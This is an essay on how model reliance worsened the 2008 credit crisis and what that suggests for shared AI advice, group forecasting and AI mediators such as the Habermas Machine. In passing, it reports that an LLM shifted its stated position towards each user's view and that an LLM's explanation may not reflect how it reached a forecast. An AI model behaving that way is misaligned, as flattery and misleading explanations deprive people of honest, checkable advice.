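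In May 2001 the Basel Committee was consulting on Basel II, a new set of rules that would give banks' own models a larger role. Daníelsson and six co-authors, including Shin and the economist Charles Goodhart, replied that the rules would make banks behave more alike in a crisis and so destabilise the system. They ended their summary of objections with "Reconsider before it is too late." Much of their argument rested on the principle already known as Goodhart's law, that a statistical relationship breaks down once officials use it for policy.

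The same document warned against relying on credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. It said that nobody regulated the agencies and that outsiders could hardly observe the quality of their estimates. This proved to be the more far-sighted objection. Basel II itself can't explain much of what followed in the United States, because banks there still did not have to apply it in mid-2008.

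### Turning BBB into triple-A

Collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, were the securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis. To make one, a bank sets up a separate company that buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for them by selling its own securities in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and earns the highest interest. Each higher tranche loses money only after the one below it has lost everything. The top tranche usually carries a triple-A rating, the highest possible.

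Mortgage securities had the same layered structure. A tranche with the modest rating of BBB might absorb losses between 3% and 5% of a mortgage pool. Its holders would lose nothing if the pool lost 3%, and everything if it lost 5%. Such tranches were hard to sell, so from the early 2000s banks bought large numbers of them, put them into CDOs and divided those into tranches again.

Between 2003 and 2007, Wall Street issued nearly $700 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) that contained mortgage securities. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, about 80% of the value of these CDOs was rated triple-A, although they consisted mostly of lower-rated pieces. The mathematical justification for turning BBB securities into triple-A ones was that if one failed, the next had only a small chance of failing at the same time, because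 loans that did well elsewhere would offset losses in one region.

The CDO's losses depended on how strongly the failures of its BBB tranches were correlated. If the failures were nearly independent, a few tranches might fail and the lowest layer of the CDO would absorb the loss. But if house prices fell everywhere, losses in many mortgage pools would pass 5% in the same year, and their BBB tranches would fail together.

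### The same average loss, but a much larger disaster

Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who had worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, developed a formula between 1987 and 1991 that shows how much correlation between borrowers matters. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace its history in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*. Vasicek considered a large pool of loans of equal size, in which every loan had the same probability p of default and the fortunes of any two borrowers had the same correlation ρ.

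One way to understand the formula is to give each borrower a score, which combines the state of the economy with the borrower's own luck:

score = √ρ × economy + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

The score and both of its parts follow a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off. For a default probability of 2%, the cut-off is −2.05, because a standard normal variable falls below −2.05 2% of the time.

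Once the state of the economy is known, only luck separates the borrowers, and in a large pool luck averages out. The share that defaults is then simply the probability that a borrower's luck is bad enough. In the worst economy in a thousand, the economy's value is −3.09, so the share is:

share defaulting = N( (−2.05 + 3.09 × √ρ) / √(1 − ρ) )

N is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. At a correlation of 0.20 that number is −0.75, and N(−0.75) is about 23%. The results for other correlations, counting each default as a total loss, are:

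| Correlation | Average loss | One-in-a-thousand loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 2% | 23% |
| 0.40 | 2% | 45% |

The average loss is 2% in every row. An investor who looked only at the average, or at results from ordinary years, would have little reason to suspect that one pool could lose more than five times as much as another in a disaster.

Later modellers recognised Vasicek's formula as a special case of the Gaussian copula, which combines separate default probabilities into one joint distribution using the correlations of a normal distribution. Copulas came to finance from insurance, where actuaries had used them to price pensions for couples, because the death of one spouse can raise the risk that the other dies soon afterwards. David X. Li, a trained actuary, saw that companies' defaults could be modelled similarly. His version could estimate when each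 company would default, while earlier ones estimated only whether it would do so within a fixed period.

The hard part was choosing the models' inputs. When the rating agency Standard & Poor's introduced its software for collateralized debt obligations in November 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of asset, such as subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and between companies in the same industry. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that such figures rested largely on judgement because there were hardly any data. The default probabilities came from records that began only in the 1990s, a period with almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession.

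Vasicek's formula can give a rough idea of which error mattered more. Suppose the triple-A tranche is the top 80% of a CDO, and investors recover 40% of the value of any security that defaults, which was the usual assumption for company debt. The tranche then starts to lose money when a third of the securities in the pool have defaulted. The probability of that is:

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
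|---|---|---|
| 2% of securities default on average | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% of securities default on average | 4.6% | 9.6% |

With the optimistic figures in the top left, a triple-A rating looks reasonable. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 makes a loss about eleven times as likely. Raising the default probability to 10%, with the correlation unchanged, makes a loss about 46 times as likely. The 0.6 and the 10% are only illustrations, but they suggest that a mistake about correlation doesn't fully explain the crisis. A decade of rising house prices had also made the estimated default probability, the model's simplest input, too low.

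### What happened to the ratings

The Commission reported that Moody's, another of the three main agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008. Nearly a third had been triple-A. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 steps on the rating scale, compared with 1.8 steps for company bonds in 2002, after a recession.

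By early 2009 banks and insurers around the world had written down the value of their assets by $520 billion. CDOs made from mortgage securities and similar assets accounted for $218 billion of this, including $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch.

Benmelech and Dlugosz also examined 533 of these CDOs. The average one held about 150 securities but was in effect one large bet on American house prices over a couple of years. Some 70% of its assets were securities backed by home loans, another 19% were pieces of other CDOs that were themselves full of housing debt, and about three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

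A second agency's rating gave investors less reassurance than they may have thought. Ratings from the three agencies had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. These figures measure how closely the ratings matched, not whether the agencies made the same errors, and good raters should agree most of the time. Still, more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, and this did not prevent the collapse. Having more than one rating seems to have helped somewhat. Among triple-A tranches of a similar type and age, those with a single rating were about 14 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Benmelech and Dlugosz take this as a sign that some issuers shopped around for the most generous agency.

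Not everyone accepts that the ratings were so bad. Ospina and Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) examined how mortgage securities without a government guarantee performed up to the end of 2013, and found that the triple-A ones "did ok" on average. NBER's summary of their work, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, puts the total loss on such securities at under $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis.

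Those findings concern the original mortgage securities, but most of the catastrophic losses were on CDOs made from their lower tranches. A mortgage pool that loses 6.5% leaves its top tranche untouched and wipes out the tranche that absorbs losses between 3% and 5%. So the triple-A ratings on the original securities could be mostly sound even though those on the CDOs were disastrous. The agencies depended most on an assumption about correlation when they rated the CDOs.

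### How far the models were to blame

In February 2009, the journalist Felix Salmon wrote in *Wired* that Li's formula had devastated the global economy. MacKenzie and Spears, who interviewed 114 people involved with these securities and models, agree that the Gaussian copula played a part in the crisis. But they think Salmon was quite wrong to focus on Li, and that it would be unreasonable to blame the models by themselves. The rating agencies had only partly adopted Li's version by the time of the crisis. The derivatives departments of investment banks used it most, but their losses were painful rather than fatal. A bank might lose a billion dollars there, while it took losses of $20 billion to $50 billion to destroy a global bank.

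The interviews also contradict the idea that the modellers accepted the computer's output without question. Eight interviews with modellers took place before the crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Five of the eight modellers gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical. Asked what was wrong with it, one replied, "I shall begin; we shall see if we run out of tape." The sample is small, and this modeller was promoting a rival model, but two of the other critics had made important contributions to the Gaussian copula.

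Traders kept using the standard model because abandoning it would have cost them money. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the bank to count the expected profit immediately, because the trader's bonus depended on it and few traders would still be at the bank in ten years. Accountants would agree only if the profit looked reasonably certain, and they judged that with the model everyone else used. The bank's risk controllers also used it to check whether the trader had hedged the position by buying other contracts to offset its risks. A trader with a better model would have appeared to have the wrong hedges, and might have lost money for years while the market kept using the worse model to set prices.

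Each month a service called Totem also asked banks to price a set of imaginary CDOs, then told each bank how close its prices were to the others'. A price near the average satisfied the accountants, and the simplest way to get one was to use the standard model with the usual inputs. J.P. Morgan's staff had invented the standard version of the model, but the bank did not at first use it for its own valuations. According to one interviewee, it switched about a year later because everyone else had done so.

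Banks also kept using the model despite clear evidence against it. In May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Many hedge funds had made the same bet on CDO tranches. When a large fund apparently began to get out, prices moved against the others, and they tried to get out too. On some days, the standard model could not reproduce market prices with any correlation value. After even worse failures in 2007 and 2008, the banks adjusted the model and continued to use it.

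Rating agencies played a central part in the disaster. Many investors could not buy anything below a certain rating, so a security's rating determined who could buy it. Bankers could download the agencies' software and try different pools of assets until they got the triple-A tranche they wanted. Two interviewees described programs that searched for the highest-yielding pool that would still get the desired rating, which in practice meant the pool investors thought riskiest. One firm that managed such CDOs had no correlation model of its own, and a senior figure there gave MacKenzie a blank stare when asked which one it used.

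Using the models also changed the risks they were supposed to measure. CDOs bought so many BBB mortgage tranches that they drove out the traditional buyers, who had examined the underlying loans carefully. The mortgages got worse and became more likely to fail together. MacKenzie and Spears call this counterperformativity, in which using a model makes it less accurate.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also concluded that the crisis came from human action and inaction, not from "computer models gone haywire". It found that regulators had failed to stop reckless lending and that banks had borrowed far too much against thin reserves. But it also found that banks and rating agencies had let models replace judgement "in too many instances", and that "risk management became risk justification". A Senate subcommittee went further and blamed inaccurate triple-A ratings in particular, according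 to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*.

These verdicts are closer than they sound. The Gaussian copula could show a catastrophic loss if someone entered a high enough correlation, as the 45% in Vasicek's table demonstrates. It tends to underestimate how often extreme events happen together, but the larger errors were in the inputs, and fees and bonuses gave people strong reasons to leave those unchanged. Still, without a model, it would have been much harder to persuade a pension fund that four-fifths of a pool of BBB mortgage securities could be treated as triple-A.

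### What carries over to AI advice

AI forecasters share inputs, as the rating agencies did. The three agencies were separate companies, but they all had to judge subprime mortgages from the same few good years. LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and their errors are correlated too. If a council consults three of them and they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources, as it was for an investor who saw three triple-A ratings on the same CDO.

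Banks' risk models and LLMs both suffer from a lack of data on rare events. The mortgage records did not include a national fall in house prices, and no amount of computing power could have made up for that. An LLM's training data cover many more kinds of disaster than the year of prices in a VaR model, which may make the LLM better at suggesting what could go wrong. But the probability it gives for a once-in-a-century flood may still be inaccurate, and the council will have few chances to check it.

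Official endorsement could make a popular AI forecaster compulsory. VaR and credit ratings did most of their damage after they became part of the rules, because banks then had a reason to lower the measured risk instead of the actual risk. Suppose a government gave flood grants only to towns where an approved AI model put the risk above 5%. Towns would soon learn which descriptions of their rivers produced estimates above 5%. They would also have less reason to pay for a second opinion, even if their engineers thought the model was poor.

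The temptation to accept a convenient number is probably even greater with an LLM. A banker needed special software to search for a pool that would pass, but a councillor who doesn't want to spend a million on barriers can reword a question several times in a minute and bring only the most reassuring answer to the meeting. Scepticism might not protect the council either. The modellers MacKenzie and Spears interviewed knew the faults of the Gaussian copula but used it anyway, because anyone who departed from the standard had to bear the consequences alone. An official who overrules the usual forecast and turns out to be wrong may face the same problem.

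The selling spiral carries over to far fewer cases, because it requires people's reactions to quickly change the thing they are forecasting. AI systems that trade shares could produce one, and so perhaps could a forecast that a bank will fail. In 2025 Daníelsson and the economist Andreas Uthemann argued that AI might either steady the financial system or destabilise it, depending partly on the goals that firms give it, and that its speed would probably make future crises more intense. Ten towns that rely on the same wrong flood forecast may all be unprepared on the same night, but their reactions to the forecast don't make the river rise.

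Debt made the banks' errors worse in a way that doesn't apply to most public decisions. A bank that has borrowed thirty times its own capital fails if its assets lose little more than 3% of their value, and its failure endangers its lenders. A town that wrongly leaves its flood barriers in storage suffers a flood, but its losses don't usually bankrupt neighboring towns.

AI advice is also harder to inspect than the old models were. Anyone who looked at Standard & Poor's assumptions could see the figure of 0.3, ask where it came from and work out what would happen if it were 0.6. An LLM contains no single number for how likely two disasters are to coincide. A council can ask it for a number and an explanation, but the LLM generates both, and the explanation may not describe how it produced its forecast.

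## How shared AI advice narrows human judgement

People who all take advice from the same AI model can come to share its errors. Suppose each councillor asks the same chatbot about the river the evening before the meeting. Their own guesses would have differed widely, but each moves partway towards the chatbot's figure, and the next day they find they roughly agree. They may take this as confirmation that the figure is right, although much of the agreement came from the chatbot.

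A single person can make a similar mistake. Say a councillor puts the chance of a flood at 10%, then reads a report on upstream snow that quadruples the odds, raising the estimate to 31%. An AI model given the same report also estimates 31%. If the councillor treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, the estimate jumps to 64%. The councillor has counted the same report twice, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this mistake does no harm when the person and the AI have separate evidence, and does more harm the more their evidence overlaps.

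### Better individual estimates, worse average

Suppose a hundred residents estimate the river's peak level. Their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, so the average of their estimates is typically off by 20/√100, or 2 centimetres. An AI model's error also averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10. The model is twice as accurate as a typical resident but much less accurate than the residents' average. Each resident now takes the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's:

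variance of a resident's error = ¼ × 20² + ¼ × 10² = 125, so the typical error is 11.2

variance of the group's error = ¼ × 2² + ¼ × 10² = 26, so the typical error is 5.1

Every resident can expect to be more accurate, but the group's average is less than half as accurate as before. All hundred estimates now contain half of the AI's error, which averaging can't remove. Together they are equivalent to only 4.8 independent estimates.

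The group also looks more reliable than before, because the spread of its estimates has halved from 20 centimetres to 10. An official who judged the average's accuracy from that spread would expect an error of about 1 centimetre, but the average is typically off by 5.

If all the residents used the advice in the way that made their own estimates most accurate, the group would do even worse. Each would give the AI 80% of the weight, which would lower the typical resident's error to 8.9 centimetres but raise the group's error to 8.0. The group's estimate is most accurate when the AI gets only about 4% of the weight, as if it were four extra residents.

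### When the same advice helps

Advice can improve the average if the residents share a mistake. Suppose they all remember a run of dry years and underestimate the level by 10 centimetres on average. The group's typical error is then √(10² + 2²), or 10.2 centimetres. If everyone gives the AI half the weight, the shared bias falls to 5 centimetres and the typical error to √(5² + 1² + 5²), or 7.1 centimetres.

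When the AI's advice gets half the weight, the group becomes more accurate if the AI's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the group's own and the two errors are unrelated. An unbiased group of eleven or fewer residents would therefore benefit, because there are too few for averaging to cancel much error. Even the hundred residents would benefit slightly if their errors were correlated at 0.1, the bottom of the range that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The advice most harms large groups whose members err independently.

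But the AI can correct the group's error only if it makes different mistakes. If it learned about the river from accounts of the same dry years and also underestimates the level by 10 centimetres, the group's estimate stays about 10 centimetres too low and its members agree more closely.

The weight people give to AI advice varies. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved about halfway from their own estimates to the AI's, and seemed to move further under time pressure. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI advice raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, though they gave it only about a quarter of the weight they should have. If the residents likewise gave the AI's advice 20% weight instead of 80%, the group's error would rise only from 2 to 2.6, because underusing good advice makes individuals less accurate but helps keep the group's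 errors independent.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Psychologists and sociologists studied this kind of influence long before LLMs. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 Zurich students into groups of twelve and asked them to estimate figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average between rounds, everyone's estimates, or no information about the others' answers.

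When students could see what others thought, their estimates drew together but the error of the group's average hardly changed. Krogh and Vedelsby's relation implies that the typical student must then have become more accurate. But the true answer, which had been in the middle of the range of estimates, was now closer to its edge, so the range would have misled anyone consulting the group. The students also became more confident, although their groups were no more accurate.

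Most of the students also guessed too low, and this shared bias may have hidden some of the damage. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 kilometres long, but their combined estimate was 338 kilometres, using a kind of average that limits the effect of huge guesses. Some students saw ordinary averages, which a few huge guesses had raised, and seeing these higher figures nudged their own guesses towards the truth.

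Other experiments on social influence have produced conflicting results. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four of these experiments, with 2,885 participants in total. Whether influence helped depended on the combination of how concentrated it was in a few members and how the initial estimates were distributed. An AI model that everyone consults is an extreme case of concentrated influence.

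### AI assistants for forecasters and doctors

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice harms a crowd's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities, such as a share index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some could consult a version of GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect how often similar things have happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

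The team had predicted that the assistants would make people's forecasts more alike and so harm the crowd. To test this, it compared medians (middle values) for each group. The errors below are on a common scale, and lower is better:

| | Control | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
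| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, both assistants made individuals more accurate and neither made the crowd less accurate. But one question, on the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the results. Many participants seem to have confused this with Bitcoin's price, and the biased assistant happened to push them towards much larger numbers. Without that question, the good assistant reduced both individuals' errors and the crowd's. The biased assistant still cut individuals' errors by about 30% but nearly doubled the crowd's, the same pattern as among the hundred residents.

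Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the assistants did not consistently harm the crowd. That is fair, but six questions are too few to settle the matter, and the team dropped the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data. It is also unclear what the crowd scores measure. The paper introduces them as a test of the median forecast, but describes taking the median of individual errors, which is not the same as the error of the median forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that the trial also doesn't show why individuals improved.

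AI advice made novices' errors less alike in a study at a large Chinese teaching hospital. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first of two experiments, novices working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and simulated majority votes of three novices were right 70.5% of the time. When an AI helped them during diagnosis, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and the votes 82.6%. Voting added about seven percentage points with the AI and less than three without it, because the assisted novices shared fewer mistakes.

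Like the residents who all remember dry years, the novices began with many of the same misconceptions, and the AI corrected some of them. They could also check its advice against the scan, had a chance of winning money for accuracy, and disagreed with the AI far more often when it was wrong. The results were less favourable when novices had the AI only during training. Individual accuracy rose to 71.0%, but shared errors lowered the votes' accuracy by 6.4 points compared with independent errors, slightly more than the 5.1-point loss without any AI.

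### Have forecasters picked up the models' errors?

Spiro, who found the correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, also looked for signs that people had absorbed those errors. This second study used 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved toward the LLMs' forecast.

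On average it was, with a correlation of 0.20. But news tends to move good forecasts towards the truth, and LLM forecasts often lie in that direction too, so this could happen even if nobody had consulted an LLM. Spiro therefore estimated both influences at once:

change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (LLM forecast − old forecast)

The last term means that when the LLMs' forecast was 10 percentage points higher than the community's, the community's forecast rose by an extra 0.23 points. This is too small to distinguish from no effect (p = 0.36; 95% confidence interval for the coefficient −0.027 to 0.073).

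The study could easily have missed an effect of that size. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a test with 179 questions would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but the study's own figures imply that about 1,300 are needed for the usual 80% chance of detection. Still, even at the top of the confidence interval, forecasters would have closed only 7% of the gap between themselves and the LLMs, far less than the half in the residents' example.

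There are better reasons to doubt that the finding applies to other groups. ChatGPT had been available to the forecasters for only about two months, and the LLM forecasts came from later models that they could not have used. Metaculus also attracts unusually skilled people, and its community forecast is a median, which would barely move if a minority of forecasters copied an LLM.

In a third study, Spiro compared how much people and LLMs overstated the chance of "yes" in each of five subjects, including technology and health. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, the human and LLM errors had a correlation of 0.87 across subjects. On technology, both overstated the chance by 25 percentage points. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, whereas people copying LLMs would produce a positive correlation.

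Spiro concludes that LLMs learned existing human biases from their training text. If so, an AI adviser would often confirm a group's shared bias instead of correcting it, and the residents who remember dry years would gain little from it. But both correlations are based on only five subjects, and the later period had only 60 questions, eight of them about technology. The change between the periods was not statistically significant.

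Luck could also explain much of the pattern. If unusually few of the earlier technology events happened, people and LLMs would both appear to have overestimated their likelihood. Spiro compared both periods with a single LLM pattern, which seems to have come mostly from the earlier questions. Luck would therefore have raised the earlier correlation much more than the later one.

### Less varied ideas and opinions

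When a group is looking for options rather than estimating a number, it may need only one very good idea, so ten versions of the same proposal are worth little more than one. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes several experiments in which AI improved individual work but made the work as a whole less varied. In the best known, by Doshi and Hauser, raters found stories more creative when the writers had seen AI plot ideas, but those stories were also more alike.

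*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons of this kind, with 1,017 participants. AI help reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect, though the confidence interval is wide (0.40 to 1.33).

Shared AI advice narrows judgement partly because an LLM gives different people similar answers. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), separate LLM sessions each produced one product idea, much as if many people had asked the same question, and variety fell sharply. Telling the LLM to make ideas bolder also reduced variety, because many of the bolder products gained similar features, particularly scents.

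AI can also widen the range of ideas. Participants in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) saw AI suggestions mixed with other people's ideas before thinking of new uses for an object. Their ideas became more varied but, on average, no more or less creative. AI suggestions may add variety when a few are mixed in with many other ideas, but reduce it when everyone starts from them.

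Using AI only to improve the wording seems safer. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), AI polishing made people's explanations more alike, but their ideas remained varied. If residents think of their own proposals and use an LLM only to tidy their letters, the council may lose little of the variety in their ideas.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking to LLMs changes people's opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 conversations with LLMs shifted people's views on a broad range of topics. These shifts were related to those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue after reading balanced material, so people may have changed their views partly because they learned relevant facts. But *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that chatting with a standard LLM had no detectable effect on people's opinions,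 while the LLM's position moved clearly towards theirs. An LLM that shifts so readily towards each user's view may make them surer of what they already believed, but it won't make its users think alike.

### When everyone follows best practice

Even good advice can slow learning if everyone follows it. Suppose ten towns all have access to the best available flood barrier. Trying a new design costs a town 100,000 and has a 5% chance of revealing an improvement worth 1 million to each town. The town that runs the trial can expect to gain only 50,000, so an AI adviser serving that town should recommend the existing barrier. But the ten towns together can expect to gain 500,000, five times what the trial costs.

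Without the AI, some towns would probably try something else, out of ignorance, pride or attachment to a local engineer's idea. If four towns a year did so, they would find the improvement after 5.4 years on average, compared with 20 years if only one did. This narrowing could also reinforce itself. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a cycle in which LLMs favour the most common patterns in their training text and people then adopt those patterns in their own writing.

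However, most organisations have yet to reach best practice, and for them convergence is an improvement. A town that forgets to service its pumps has much more to gain from standard advice than from an experimental barrier, and other towns learn very little from its neglect. The lost experiments matter more in fields where most organisations already follow best practice, though a government could replace some of them by paying a few towns to test new designs. Any estimate of the long-run loss is a guess, because one-off experiments with writers and forecasters can't measure it.

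### Judging before seeing the advice

If people record their own estimates before they consult the AI, the group keeps its independent judgements and can decide afterwards how much weight to give the AI's estimate. The hundred unbiased residents could then give it a weight of 4% and keep their error just under 2 centimetres.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining human and AI judgement in decisions with two possible answers. In the first, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer, so the result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI. In the second, which is the usual method, one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The comparison used over 41,000 existing judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos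 and reoffending. The first method did better in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

Separate judgements did better because people often reject good advice. When a correct AI contradicted someone's first judgement, that person switched only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the usual method of advising people worked better. They kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Separate judgements did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and a much weaker AI could reverse the result.

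The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from independence. It also did poorly when people could hardly do the task. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews without help were right only 51% of the time, and some forms of AI advice with explanations worked better there.

Working alone first also takes time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic question and write a reasoned decision. With 30 minutes, people who began without an LLM wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had one from the start. With only ten minutes, those who had an LLM from the start wrote better essays. People who never had an LLM also did well in the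 longer session, so the benefit seems to come from the independent work rather than from adding an LLM later. A council with a month to decide should probably start without the AI, though it may do better to ask the AI at once if it expects a flood that night.

There is less evidence on whether AI advice narrows the ideas people come up with. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people thought of arguments to support health claims. Those who had to write three of their own before using an LLM produced more arguments, and theirs were less like the LLM's. But they also spent about two minutes longer on the task, and the arguments they wrote first couldn't have been copied from the LLM.

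### Giving people different advice

A group can also keep the advice but vary it. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), Wan and Kalman adapted Doshi and Hauser's story experiment by having one LLM generate plot ideas as ten personas with different backgrounds and tastes. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83, compared with 91 for plots from the original experiment's instructions. Writers who could use the varied plots produced stories no more alike than those of writers without AI. In the original experiment, a single AI idea had raised similarity by 0.9 points.

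The new experiment had 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also had no group of writers who received the original, more uniform plots. Personas are still a poor substitute for a variety of people. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* tested three models and found that simulated personas produced less varied metaphors than every human group.

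For forecasts, the advisers must make different mistakes, not just express themselves differently. If each of the hundred residents had a separate adviser with independent errors, the group's typical error would fall from 2 centimetres to 1.1. If the advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, roughly the correlation that remained between Spiro's three models after the correction for luck, the group's typical error would be 3.7 centimetres. That is better than the 5.1 with one shared adviser but worse than the 2 with no advice. The advice would improve the group's average only if the correlation were below about 0.11.

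Giving each person several AI advisers can also help, up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), consulting three AI advisers made people more accurate in most cases, even when the three disagreed. When people consulted five advisers and the advice split almost evenly, they were no more accurate than before.

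## AI mediators and summaries that lose disagreement

Even if residents form their opinions independently, an AI tool can lose their disagreements when it combines those opinions into one text. Suppose four residents want flood barriers along the high street every spring, and a fifth warns that the barriers will push the water into Mill Lane. An AI mediator might write a statement that answers the warning, leaves it out, or is too vague to show the conflict. In the last two cases, a council that reads only the statement can't tell that the residents disagreed.

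### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member dealt privately with the machine and never talked to the others. Each question took about 15 minutes.

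Members first write their opinions, which average 65 words. An LLM reads them all and drafts many candidate statements, for example 32. A second model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements. The machine uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election, under a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

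The group sees only the statements that do best in this simulated election. Members rank these statements, and their rankings decide the winner. Each member then writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, then runs another simulated election. The group votes again, and members choose between the first winner and the winner of the second vote.

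### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The team trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the team controlled for length. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with experienced facilitators.

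The critiques seem to have helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, perhaps partly because they had put more effort into it. The team therefore ran another experiment, in which the machine wrote some of the revised statements without the critiques. Groups ranked those statements below the ones that used the critiques.

Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when members exchanged opinions without a mediator. The team measured division by the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed, with a larger gap meaning less division. If four of five members agree and one disagrees, the gap is 60 percentage points. If the fifth member then agrees too, the gap rises to 100, whether that member has learned something or has given in.

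Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim about fairness in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They reported that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight. Their evidence comes from software that converts texts into numbers to measure how similar their meanings are. They call this measure imperfect, since a good compromise may use ideas that nobody suggested. The measure may also miss the difference between mentioning an objection and accepting it. For example, "Put up the barriers despite the risk to Mill Lane" would probably count as quite similar to the fifth resident's warning.

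### Where the fifth resident's warning can disappear

Disagreement can vanish through the choice of what to optimise. Suppose the machine has drafted three statements for the five residents, who would give them these approval scores out of 10:

| Statement | Each of the four | Fifth resident | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Put up barriers every spring | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| B: Protect the town in a way that is fair to everyone | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 6 |
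| C: Put up barriers every spring, once Mill Lane has pumps | 7 | 9 | 7.4 | 7 |

The Habermas Machine uses a ranked election, which picks A because four of the five members prefer it to each of the other statements. A rule based on average approval picks B, although B settles nothing. Only a rule that favours the least satisfied member picks C, which deals with the warning. An earlier version of the machine used approval scores in both of these ways, but scores let people gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement. Every rule favours some kinds of statement over others, and whoever runs the tool chooses the rule.

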